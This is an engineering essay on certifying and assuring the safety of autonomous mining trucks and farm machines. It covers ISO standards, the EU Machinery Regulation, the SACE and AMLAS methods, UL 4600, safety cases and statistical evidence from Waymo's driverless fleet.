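Suppose a mine runs 50 trucks for 6,000 hours a year each, or 300,000 hours in total. At the upper limit of level *d*, the function would fail dangerously about once in three years, and many of those failures would occur with nothing in the truck's path. Under the earlier invented figures for wet roads, a truck whose function worked perfectly would hit a vehicle every two years.

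### Standards for mining and farm machines

ISO 19014 adapts this approach to earth-moving machinery. The builder analyses the machine's control systems, assigns a required performance level to each safety-related one, and then meets requirements for hardware, environmental testing, software and data transmission. The series covers hazards that arise when a safety control system fails, such as a loss of steering. It largely excludes hazards that arise without a failure, such as when correctly working brakes cannot stop the machine on a slippery surface.

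The 2019 edition of ISO 17757 sets safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous machines in earth-moving and mining, and for the systems and infrastructure that support them. One of its central terms is the autonomous operating zone, the designated area in which machines may run without an operator. A mine can limit hazardous interactions by controlling who enters the zone. But a water cart has to enter to do its job, so access control alone does not remove that hazard.

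The equivalent standard for farm machinery is ISO 18497, revised in 2024. According to Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues (2025), in *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture*, it covers design principles for automated functions in tractors, implements and self-propelled machines, methods for verifying those functions, and the information users need about safe working practices and remaining risks.

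| Standard | Faults from the development process | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13849 | Measures against systematic failure; requirements for software development | Only among the parts that carry out a safety function |
| IEC 62061 | Avoidance of systematic hardware failures; control of systematic faults | Machines that work in coordination, but not the wider site |
| ISO 19014 | Requirements for hardware, software and data transmission in earth-moving machines | Mainly effects of a failed control system |
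| ISO 17757 | Safety requirements for the machines and their supporting systems | Operating zones, perception and infrastructure; the mine still has to assess its own roads and traffic |
| ISO 18497 | Design principles and verification methods for automated functions | Obstacles, people, implements and the limits of the working area |

A supplier could meet all the relevant standards and still leave the mine with an unsafe combination. The Global Mining Guidelines Group's 2021 white paper, *System Safety for Autonomous Mining*, advises mines to confirm, before relying on standards alone, that they are using the equipment as intended and that the standards make it possible to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

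### The EU Machinery Regulation

In the European Union, the standards support a legal requirement. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. A corrigendum of July 2023 moved the date from 14 January, which some publications give, including the one by Piovaccari and colleagues. Sellers may continue to supply machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027. The regulation covers driverless haul trucks as mobile machinery, but not cars with EU vehicle approval or seagoing ships.

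Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, then apply the CE marking to declare compliance. The European Union justifies this in the regulation's recitals by saying that the manufacturer knows the design and production process best. That is a good reason to rely on the manufacturer's assessment of systematic faults inside the truck, but a weaker reason to rely on its assessment of interactions at a mine it may never have visited.

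The manufacturer must assess the risks of intended use, foreseeable misuse and foreseeable abnormal situations. A wet haul road is surely foreseeable, so the manufacturer should at least give the truck's stopping distance on one. The assessment must also cover interactions between machines arranged and controlled to work as an integral whole. A supplier that sells trucks and dispatch software as one system would have to assess how they affect each other.

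That duty probably would not cover a contractor's water cart with a human driver, because nobody controls the cart together with the trucks. If the mine automated its carts and put them under the same dispatch system as the trucks, the duty would cover the interaction between them. The mine might then take on the duty itself, since the law treats a company that makes machinery for its own use as a manufacturer.

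Some of the detailed requirements in the section on control systems concern interactions. A machine must not start unexpectedly when a lost network connection returns, and foreseeable human errors must not lead to hazardous situations. Both rules are relevant to the near miss in Western Australia, where two trucks drove off after staff deactivated the vehicles that were holding them in place. European law did not apply there, but a supplier selling the same system in Europe would have to explain why that restart was safe.

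The regulation also defines when a change to a machine requires a new assessment. A modification is "substantial" if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. Larger trays on the trucks might qualify if the extra load required measures to keep them stable. A software update planned by the manufacturer would not qualify, although the original risk assessment should have covered it. Doubling the watering would not qualify either, because it changes only the road.

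### The supervisor

The regulation introduces the category of autonomous mobile machinery, which Piovaccari and colleagues describe as mobile machinery that ensures all essential safety functions in its travel and working area without an operator's permanent involvement. According to CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a summary from the European farm machinery industry, such machinery has a supervisory function, through which it sends information and alerts to a supervisor who can stop and restart it.

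Marea de Koning, who studied the safety of off-road machinery at Tampere University, describes two further requirements in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's newsletter, *Safety Systems* (2025). The machine must perform its safety functions by itself even when a remote supervisor orders an action. For example, if the control room restarts a truck while a mechanic is standing in front of it, the truck must not move. The machine must also be unable to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

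Stopping when it loses supervision is sensible for one truck, but a network failure can then stop the whole fleet at once. People may have to walk among the trucks to recover them, which is how the operators in Western Australia were endangered.

Supervising a fleet that rarely needs help can easily become the "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" that the regulation tells manufacturers to avoid. De Koning argues in Tampere University's *Advancing the safety of AI-driven machinery requires closer collaboration with humans* (2024) that boredom, confusion and excessive trust in automation make it impractical to rely on human intervention. A supervisor's approval of a restart is therefore weak evidence that the restart is safe.

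### Learned safety functions and the AI Act

The regulation requires an independent organisation, known as a notified body, to assess any safety component, or safety system built into a machine, that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The law firm Gowling WLG, in its article *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), interprets this as covering any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions.

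The wording may be narrower than that, because the regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving", which could mean only systems that keep learning after delivery. The network that missed the dusty pickup had stopped learning before it entered service, so on the narrow reading it would not need an outside assessment on this ground. The wider reading makes more sense for safety, but manufacturers need an official answer before they plan their assessments.

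Even on the wider reading, where the learned system is built into a machine, the compulsory assessment covers only the learned system. A notified body could examine how well the network detects vehicles without examining whether the truck can stop for them on a wet road.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, changed how the EU's AI Act applies to machinery. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery from the list of products directly subject to the act's requirements for high-risk systems to a list subject to only a few of the act's provisions. The European Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation itself still applies from 20 January 2027.

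Lawmakers wanted to avoid overlap between the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis from a French organisation that follows occupational safety in Europe, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for an AI safety component and the whole machine. Meanwhile, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to demonstrate compliance. EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

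Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the change for leaving machinery without equivalent AI rules for two years. Its example is a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake does not recognise a person, with no record of whether the sensors, training data or AI system was at fault.

The criticism is partly right, because the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's detailed rules on training data. But the omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for products to 2 August 2028, so they would not have applied to machinery before then even if it had stayed on the first list. The greater risk is that the Commission misses its deadline, because the AI Act's rules would not then apply to machinery automatically.

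The Machinery Regulation requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to keep records of their safety-related decisions for a year. If the brake in the forklift example counts as such a system, the data would exist. But the records are only for demonstrating compliance when a national authority asks, so the requirement gives the driver or a safety representative no right to see them.

### Six areas that existing rules do not cover well

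Before the EU adopted the new regulation, de Koning and Ghabcheloo examined how far such machines could comply with the existing rules and identified six areas of difficulty (*Machine safety conformance limitations for highly automated and autonomous heavy-duty mobile machinery*, 2023). The table illustrates each with the haul truck.

| Area | How it could appear on the haul truck |
|---|---|
| Failures at run time | Dust gradually degrades a sensor's view during a shift, and there is no driver to notice |
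| Failures of algorithms | The code runs correctly, but the network does not recognise a dusty pickup |
| Convoluted architecture | The driving software, dispatch system and backup controller can all change the speed, and nobody can easily tell which one prevails |
| Intended behaviour derived from data | Training images, instead of a written requirement, determine what counts as a vehicle |
| Quality of integration | The trucks and the radio network each meet their specifications, but position messages arrive too late |
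| Limits of formal verification | Engineers can prove that the code enforces the speed limit, but not that the limit suits the road |

Algorithms and behaviour learned from data fail mainly in systematic ways, and both are hard to certify without a written requirement to check them against. Better standards for testing learned systems could make this easier. Integration failures are closer to systemic, so a standard aimed at one manufacturer can do less about them.

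The Machinery Regulation addresses some of these difficulties by treating separately sold software that performs a safety function as a safety component, and by covering foreseeable changes in a learning machine's behaviour. De Koning nevertheless argued in 2025 that the law had made manufacturers' work harder, because it was still unclear which standards a highly automated machine should meet.

She proposes a safety reasoning module that would assess risks as the machine works and choose a response. On the watered road, it could slow the truck as soon as braking proved weaker than expected. An ordinary safety function, by contrast, gives a fixed response to a defined event, such as stopping a machine when someone breaks a light beam.

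The module could handle conditions that nobody had listed, but it would also need assurance. If it relied on machine learning, it would have the same difficulties with algorithms and data. A module based on written rules would be easier to check but would recognise fewer situations. When de Koning summarised her research, nobody had yet shown how well such a module works, and she named building and evaluating one as the next task.

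She also proposes five levels of controllability, which describe how well the machine and its supervisor can together prevent harm. The levels depend on how much information the machine has about a hazard and how well it can respond, given human reaction times. Suppose a supervisor needs ten seconds to understand an alert and act on it, during which a truck at 40 km/h covers 111 metres. The truck needs another 52 metres to react and stop on the wet road, so the supervisor would need a warning about 163 metres before the parked vehicle. The sensors detect it at 45 metres. A human can usefully close a wet road in advance, but the truck has to be responsible for the emergency stop.

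### Driverless farm machines

Farms have fewer barriers than mines. *Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery* (2025) sets out what Germany's Commission for Occupational Health and Safety and Standardization (KAN) expects of these machines. KAN, which brings together employers, employees, federal and state governments, and accident insurers, welcomes automation in principle, partly because at least half of the accidents with manually operated machines happen when people climb on or off them.

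KAN wants manufacturers to define danger zones on the assumption that the public can generally enter them. Manufacturers should also consider changes while the machine is working, such as another vehicle driving into the area. The machine must reliably detect people, including children and people with impaired abilities, and KAN considers current driver-assistance systems inadequate for this. Those systems only help an operator who is still responsible, so a manufacturer cannot simply remove the operator and rely on them.

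KAN also treats a tractor and the implement attached to it as one combination. A wide implement can hit someone whom the tractor would miss, so the tractor's safety system must detect what is attached. If the combination is unsafe, the tractor should not move off. The machine can then check the interaction between the two products every time it starts. The combination is legally awkward because many tractors have their own approval rules, while the implement falls under the Machinery Regulation.

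Existing tests meet only some of these demands. Piovaccari and colleagues found no internationally recognised certification process for farm robots and compared test protocols from Japan and France. In the Japanese tractor test, assessors place standard obstacles representing a seated person in front of and behind the machine. The machine must warn people nearby and stop without touching the obstacles. The French protocols add a heated child dummy, either standing or lying in two orientations. KAN also wants adult dummies, kneeling postures and everyday clothing.

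In one French test, the robot stays still in a chamber that produces fog and rain while assessors check whether it detects an obstacle. This isolates the sensors well but doesn't test braking on wet ground. A robot could pass it, pass a separate stopping test on dry ground, and still fail to stop in the rain. To find that problem, assessors would need a moving test that combines rain with wet ground.

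### Responsibility at the mine

Mining regulators in Australia focus on what mine operators must do to keep people safe. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), a guideline for mines in New South Wales, starts from the principle that introducing autonomous machines must not increase the risk to workers. Mine operators must consider every foreseeable situation in which people could encounter the machines, including inspections, repairs and road maintenance.

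The guideline's list of matters to assess includes the weather, road design, communications, mode selection and the recovery of stopped machines. Under the guideline, operators should also review how the machines perform in all anticipated environmental conditions. A mine that did this would have a good chance of finding the watered-road hazard, although the list does not mention watering. The guideline also expects operators to apply functional safety to critical engineering controls and regularly verify that those controls work. It does not offer a certificate that would fulfil these duties.

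The regulator warns in particular against using autonomous machines more widely without reassessing the risk, because existing controls may weaken or become insufficient. A similar problem appeared on public roads during San Francisco's power cut, when Waymo's fleet had grown too large for an old confirmation rule.

Western Australia has a dedicated code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, which the New South Wales guideline recommends as further reading. An Australian court can generally treat an approved code as evidence of what people knew about a hazard and how they could control it, while a guideline usually has less legal weight. Western Australia's regulator also publishes lessons from incidents, such as its report on the two trucks that drove off. That report is more useful than a general list to a mine planning a recovery procedure, because it shows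 how workers misunderstood the trucks' modes. The New South Wales list, however, covers hazards that have not yet caused an incident.

The Global Mining Guidelines Group published a guideline on functional safety for autonomous systems in 2020 and a white paper on system safety a year later. The group explains in the white paper that functional safety does not adequately cover systems that depend on human behaviour or whose decisions come from complex sensor processing or machine learning. It calls such systems "non-deterministic", although the term does not strictly fit a network that has stopped learning.

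Functional safety remains part of the wider approach, alongside systems integration, human factors, hazardous materials and compliance with standards. The white paper also recommends that engineers rely on independent conventional software or on mechanical or procedural controls, because they will probably be unable to credit learned software with a large reduction in risk. The radar brake suggested earlier for the haul truck is one such control.

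### Whether interactions can be certified

Certification already covers some interactions between systems. Aviation rules for large aircraft, which Nick Tudor describes in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's newsletter, require designers to assess systems "separately and in relation to other systems" and to ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. This works reasonably well when one manufacturer controls the design and can treat the aircraft as the boundary of the system. It does not guarantee safety, since regulators certified the 737 MAX even though its software relied on one sensor at a time.

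European drone regulation also covers the operation, with stricter requirements for some drones depending on where and how people fly them. According to Tudor, catastrophic failures must not exceed 10⁻⁷ per flight hour at one level of operational risk and 10⁻⁸ at the next. A mine could similarly approve a truck for a quiet haul road but not for a busy junction. However, limits on failure rates would still not cover the watered road.

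Mines also change much faster than aircraft designs. If a mine made one relevant change a month, such as a new ramp, contractor or watering schedule, and an outside assessor needed six weeks to examine each one, the site certificate would never be up to date. De Koning considers it practically impossible to anticipate every way a hazard can emerge, which is another reason to doubt that a certificate could cover all interactions at a site.

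But leaving everything to management is risky, because procedures depend on people who may misunderstand the machines, as they did in Western Australia. An operator assessing its own mine also has a commercial reason to accept a risk that an independent assessor might challenge. A supplier could use the claim that interactions can "only be managed" as an excuse to leave the mine with hazards that better design would have removed.

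Certification makes sense where somebody can define and control both sides of an interaction, such as a truck and its dispatch system. For other interactions, a certificate is most useful if it states the conditions it depends on. The haul truck's certificate could state that the truck stops within 45 metres from 40 km/h if the road allows a deceleration of at least 1.9 m/s². The mine could measure deceleration after each watering and, if it found only 1.5 m/s², lower the limit to 36 km/h until the road dried. The supplier would be responsible for the stopping distance and the mine for the road. This still depends on somebody recognising that grip matters and including it as a condition.

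## Safety cases and evidence from operation

If a truck's certificate holds only where the road allows a deceleration of 1.9 m/s², the safety case must include evidence that the road does. In the safety case, the supplier and the mine set out why they consider the trucks acceptably safe at this site. The argument is often drawn as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes. Engineers start with a claim and split it into smaller ones until a piece of evidence can support each. They also attach the assumptions under which each claim holds.

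### An argument with two branches

The top claim for the haul trucks could be that they are acceptably safe on this mine's roads, which they share with water carts, contractors and maintenance crews. One branch would cover random hardware failure, using calculations like those for the brake valves. The table outlines the branches for systematic and systemic failure.

| Branch | Claim | Evidence | How the evidence could mislead |
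|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic | The specification suits the mine's loads and slopes | Review records that trace each limit to its data, including the loaded mass | Reviewers compare documents with each other and never with a truck |
| Systematic | The software meets the specification | Code reviews, tests and proofs | The tests repeat a mistake in the specification |
| Systematic | Later changes introduce no new mistakes | Change records and repeated tests | Nobody records a change outside the software, such as larger trays |
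| Systemic | The analysts have found the hazardous interactions | Hazard scenarios from a workshop that included the road crew and contractors | The analysts leave somebody out of the drawing |
| Systemic | Trucks, roads and other vehicles stay safe together | Simulation of the whole haul road, then field trials with loaded trucks on watered roads | The simulator uses dry-road grip |
| Systemic | Trucks reach a safe state when conditions exceed their limits | Trials of fallback behaviour, such as stopping when radio contact drops | The trials stop one truck at a time, but a network failure stops them all |

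The evidence in the systematic branch is partly indirect, because a review record shows that somebody looked for mistakes but does not show that none remain. The evidence in the systemic branch is more direct, but it covers only the situations that somebody chose to simulate or try. Simulations and trials can correct each other. If the simulator predicts that a truck will stop in 52 metres on a watered road and a real truck takes 58, the engineers need to correct the simulator before they rely on its other results.

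Some hazards, such as the watered road, fit in both branches. The mine can put a hazard like this in either, provided the evidence covers both the supplier's braking data and the mine's watering schedule.

### Why sound parts can make an unsafe whole

Complex machines contain many components, and *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) observes that each usually comes with its own safety arguments. On the haul road, three such arguments could all be correct:

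- The truck's supplier shows that the truck stops within 45 metres from 40 km/h, assuming a deceleration of at least 1.9 m/s².
- The sensor's manufacturer shows that the sensor detects a vehicle at 45 metres, assuming that dust in the air stays below a limit.
- The road crew shows that its watering keeps the dust below that limit.

The road crew's work makes the manufacturer's assumption true and the supplier's false. The truck hits the parked vehicle even though nobody made a mistake in their own argument.

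An engineer can look for such gaps by listing each assumption with whoever guarantees it. The road crew guarantees that dust stays below the limit, for example, but nobody guarantees a deceleration of at least 1.9 m/s². This check works only for assumptions that somebody wrote down, and a supplier that had tested only on dry roads might not have thought of grip as an assumption.

Small doubts also add up. Suppose the case depends on 20 claims, each with a 1% chance of being false. If the doubts are independent, the chance that at least one claim is false is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Reducing that to 1% would require each claim to have only about a 0.05% chance of being false. The engineers must also show that the 20 claims together imply that the mine is safe, and this step failed on the watered road.

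*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes a related mistake. As machines contain more AI, people shift their attention from the safe use of AI to "safe AI", which the paper calls the opposite of what is needed. For the truck, this mistake would mean spending the whole budget on a network that recognises dusty pickups, when an independent radar brake might reduce the risk more.

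### SACE: an argument for the whole machine

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York, gives a method for building safety cases for autonomous systems. It divides the top claim in two. The system must be sufficiently safe inside the conditions its developers defined for autonomous operation, and remain so if it ends up outside them. The current version, from July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage.

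| SACE stage | What it could involve for the haul truck |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Define the roads, surfaces, weather and other vehicles the truck must deal with |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Identify cases such as a truck approaching a parked pickup on a watered road and keeping to 40 km/h |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Require the truck always to be able to stop within its sensor range |
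| 4. Safety requirements | Turn that rule into requirements for speed, detection and braking |
| 5. Design | Justify the choice of sensors, software and backup functions |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Examine how the chosen design could fail, including missed detections |
| 7. Operation outside the context | Make the truck recognise a road that is too slippery and respond safely |
| 8. Verification | Test the subsystems and the whole truck |

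A hazardous scenario in SACE combines a situation, a state of the environment and a decision by the machine. Keeping to 40 km/h is safe on a dry road but dangerous on a watered one, so analysts have to record all three. STPA handles control actions in context in a similar way.

Much depends on how finely the developers describe the environment. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose developers list "walls" but not what the walls are made of, even though some sensors cannot detect a translucent wall. But too much detail makes the number of combinations unmanageable. For the haul truck, "road" is too coarse, and "road, with the deceleration it allows" is probably fine enough.

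Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario on an urban street, so they ask developers for a separate argument that the list is good enough, supported by reviews, simulations and data from machines in service. A reviewer can then see how hard the developers looked for unlisted scenarios, although the argument doesn't remove them.

Stage 7 is the most demanding stage for the watered road. A truck can respond safely to leaving its operating context only if it detects that it has left, and the hypothetical truck has no sensor for grip. Its developers would have to add one, obtain the water cart's position, or keep the truck off any road that might be wet.

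The method covers only activities before deployment and concentrates on one machine. It includes that machine's interactions with others but not the additional hazards that arise when several machines work together, so a network failure that stops a mine's whole fleet needs further analysis. Hawkins and colleagues also assume that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined, although they consider it extremely hard to define.

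### AMLAS: an argument for the learned part

SACE leaves learned components to a companion method called AMLAS, which Paterson and colleagues present in six stages. Suppose the trucks use a neural network to detect vehicles. The engineers would

1. define the network's role on the truck and the conditions in which it works;
2. turn the truck's safety requirements into requirements for the network, such as detecting a parked vehicle at 45 metres despite dust and low sun;
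3. show that the training and test images represent those conditions;
4. justify how they trained the network;
5. test it on images it has not met before;
6. show that it still meets the requirements on the truck.

The dusty pickup should come up at the second or third step, because someone has to decide which kinds of vehicle and lighting the images must include. If nobody mentions dust, all the later evidence can look good despite the omission.

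The last step matters because the network on the truck may differ from the one that passed the tests. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a road-sign detector. To run it on a small computer in the car, the engineers have to store its numbers with less precision, which can make it less accurate, so they repeat the tests on that computer. AMLAS also includes a log of assumptions about the hardware and the inputs the network will receive. The engineers repeat the deployment stage whenever they update the component.

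Researchers have applied AMLAS to a system that recommends doses for sepsis patients, to emergency braking for pedestrians, and to wildfire alerts. When a team applied it to prostate cancer diagnosis, use in practice revealed hazardous conditions that the designers had missed, such as the system identifying a cancer correctly but marking too little of the tissue. The team then reconsidered its hazard analysis. These cases show that people can use AMLAS and that it can lead them to correct their work, but they include no comparison with projects that used another method.

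Paterson and colleagues say engineers must combine AMLAS with SACE or a similar method, because safety is a property of the whole system. They leave open how to define precise metrics for a network's safety requirements and how to justify the choice of data.

*The Safety of Autonomy* adds two analyses between SACE and AMLAS. The first covers errors in how the machine perceives its surroundings, such as failing to detect a pickup. The second covers decisions that would be unsafe even with perfect perception, such as setting a speed limit based on the truck's empty mass. Better training images would help the machine detect the pickup but would not correct the speed limit.

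### UL 4600 and two later proposals

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles working in a team, such as a platoon, and human contributions such as maintenance. Its numbered clauses contain more detailed prompts for what the safety case should address. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) lists the five classes of prompt: mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended and pitfall. Pitfall prompts are useful because they make developers consider known mistakes as well as good practice.

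UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* reports a presentation on this approach by the safety researcher Philip Koopman. The standard sets goals for the argument instead of prescribing a design. These goals cover systematic design defects and interactions with bicycles, motorcycles and construction vehicles, so the standard covers both branches of the haul-truck argument.

UL 4600 sets no pass or fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. Two suppliers could both follow it and accept very different risks, so a mine operator still has to read the safety case and decide whether the risk is low enough. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) considers the car industry's ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for highly automated vehicles and recommends complementing them with UL 4600 and ISO 5083, another standard for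 automated driving.

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) analyse why safety arguments for autonomous AI-based systems are uncertain. They identify the gaps that engineers would have to close to match the integrity of conventional safety-critical systems. They propose a framework that combines several extensions to conventional assurance, but expect it only to "go some way" toward reducing the gaps.

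That caution seems justified in the haul-truck example, because the doubts there have different sources. More test images would reduce the doubt about whether the network detects dusty pickups, but would not help determine whether 45 metres is far enough or whether the trucks' behaviour will change how other people drive.

DNV (2026), in announcing its paper *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, is more optimistic about existing methods and calls them a robust starting point. It recommends modelling the entire system, including people and surroundings; assessing risk in a modular way; using structured arguments to link claims to evidence; and continuing assurance as the system changes. DNV sells assurance services, so it has a commercial interest in continuing assurance, but the watered road shows why a single assessment would not be enough.

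The whole-system model and the modular assessment can conflict. A mine might divide its risks into detection, braking and road maintenance, but water affects all three. Engineers who treat it separately in each module could miss that watering the road improves detection but makes braking worse. The division works only if the whole-system model carries a change in one module into the others.

### Checking the argument while the trucks work

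A standard definition limits a safety case to a given application in a given environment. Koopman (2025) asks in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* whether that definition is broken, because real environments change and nobody can define them completely. One answer is to treat the description of the environment as assumptions and check them while the machine is in use.

The hazard log is a good place to keep them. The entry for the watered road could name the claim it supports, the assumption about grip, the person responsible and the measurement that would reveal a problem. An entry should stay open until measurements show that the fix works, because an update may not end the problem. Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after an update.

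Leveson builds early-warning indicators from such assumptions, including those behind engineering decisions and management controls and those about coordination between controllers. For the mine, examples could be that roads allow enough deceleration, that supervisors check the watering log, and that the road crew and the control room use the same map.

UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which link a measurement to a claim in the safety case. Each indicator has a threshold, and crossing it means that the evidence no longer supports the claim. A monthly count of near misses therefore becomes an indicator only when someone links it to a claim and sets a threshold.

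Suppose the claim is that watered sections almost always allow trucks to brake at 1.9 m/s² or more when the speed limit is 40 km/h. Ordinary driving is poor evidence for this, because a truck that slows gently at 1 m/s² shows only that the road allows at least that much. To test the claim, the mine would have to make a truck brake hard on a clear stretch after each watering and record the deceleration.

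Suppose the mine makes 200 such tests a month and withdraws the claim if three or more fall short. If the true rate of shortfalls is 0.5%, it expects one a month. The probability of three or more by chance is about 8% each month, or roughly one false alarm a year. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but delay the response to a real change. Since the response is only to slow the trucks on wet roads, the mine can accept the false alarms that come with a low threshold.

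The indicators can also miss hazards that nobody has identified, because people choose them from the hazards they already know. The mine would therefore need to examine unexplained events as well, such as a truck that stopped later than predicted.

### Updates and the fleet

Before an update, engineers carry out an impact analysis, tracing which claims the change could affect and renewing the evidence for them. The effects can reach claims that seem unrelated. For example, if the supplier retrains the truck's network to recognise dusty pickups, the new network might need 0.2 seconds more to process each image.

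The mine has lowered the limit on watered roads to 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, at which the truck stops in 43.3 metres. The extra 0.2 seconds adds 2 metres, making the stopping distance 45.3 metres, just beyond the sensor range. The update solves the problem with the dusty pickup but removes the margin on watered roads, and a team that repeated only the detection tests would report an improvement without finding the lost margin.

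A software update can put the same fault into all 50 trucks at once, whereas a worn valve on one truck does not necessarily mean that the valves on the other 49 are worn. Suppose a new fault causes dangerous behaviour once in 1,000 truck-hours, and the mine needs 24 hours after the first event to restore the old software.

| Trucks with the update | Average time to the first event | Further events expected before restoration |
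|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 hours | 1.2 |
| 5 | 200 hours | 0.12 |

Starting with five trucks reduces the harm but makes the fault take longer to find. The five trucks need to run for about 3,000 truck-hours, or 25 days of continuous work, for a 95% chance of at least one event. This assumes the trigger can occur on any day. If the trigger is the first heavy rain of the season, 25 dry days would not produce the event, and all 50 trucks could then meet the trigger within the same hour. The mine should therefore choose the conditions for the trial as carefully as its length.

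A rollback, which restores the previous version of the software, is an important safeguard, but it does not reverse changes in procedure. If the mine had stopped washing its pickups because the new network coped with dust, a rollback would put the old network back on a site with more dusty pickups than before. The mine's rollback plan therefore needs to list changes in procedure as well.

Many software teams already automate the training and release of their models and monitor them for declining performance. DNV's *AssuranceOps* (2026) considers these practices essential but insufficient where the consequences of failure are severe. On the truck, monitoring might show that the network is as accurate as ever even when the stopping distance exceeds the sensor range.

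### What a clean record can show

Operating records are also evidence for the top claim, and the 3/n rule for failure-free demands applies to miles too. If harmful events occur independently at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of none in N miles is e^(−rN), which is about 5% when r is 3/N. At any higher rate, N miles with no harmful events would be even less likely, so 3/N is the 95% upper bound on the rate. One event in N miles raises the bound to about 4.7/N.

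The largest real example is Waymo's analysis of its driverless taxis. According to Waymo, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares the number of crashes they had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports each reduction as both a percentage and a number of crashes, so the approximate crash counts can be calculated.

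| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

Chance is very unlikely to explain these differences. With three events, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. Even 8.8 would be 85% below the human figure, if that figure is right.

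The human figure is less certain. Waymo corrects it for where in each city its cars drive and for injuries that nobody reports to the police, but not for the time of day or for unreported crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments. The last omission probably makes the human record look better than it is. An independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, counts 64 crashes serious enough to report to police in about 50 million driverless miles.

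Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that this rate was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers. Austin was the exception, with a higher rate for Waymo. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two findings need not conflict, because the IIHS study ended in 2024 and includes crashes without injuries.

The evidence strongly supports the claim that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than average drivers on the surface streets of these cities. It is weaker for four other claims that a safety case might need:

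- **Freeways.** Waymo excludes them, so the figures provide no evidence about the closed lanes its cars entered in 2026.
- **Deaths.** Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes alone.
- **The newest software.** The figures combine many releases. Human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with serious injury per million miles, so a new release would need 3/0.21, or about 14 million, miles without one to show a lower rate by itself. Five million such miles would leave an upper bound of 0.6 per million, almost three times the human rate.
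- **Harm without a crash.** A stalled car that delays an ambulance does not appear in the figures unless somebody hits it.

Waymo says the analysis does not establish that its cars are safe enough. It uses a safety case to judge whether they are before releasing software, and treats the crash record as a later check on the process.

### One disturbance, many vehicles

The 3/N rule breaks down when one event affects many vehicles. During San Francisco's power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars made nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. Because one power cut caused these stops, they count as a single event. The 95% interval for a single event is about 0.025 to 5.6 events, or 40 to 8,900 stops at 1,600 stops per event. If the stops had been independent, the interval would have been about 1,520 to 1,680 stops.

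A clean record can mislead in the same way. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts Waymo's Bay Area fleet at more than 800 cars at the time of the outage. If 800 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 29 million miles in a year without a city-wide disturbance, and the rule would put the rate of mass stoppages below about one in 10 million miles. But the fleet would not have met the condition that causes mass stoppages, so the year's record would be no evidence of how it copes with one.

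The sample size for estimating the risk of a mass stoppage is the number of city-wide disturbances the fleet has experienced. If a fleet gets through n comparable disturbances without a mass stoppage, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a mass stoppage in the next disturbance is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Disturbances without a mass stoppage | Upper bound for the next one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
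| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

Reaching 59 disturbances would take about 30 years at two a year. Doubling the fleet would double the miles without adding disturbances. It would also weaken the older evidence, since a remote team that coped with 400 cars might not cope with 800.

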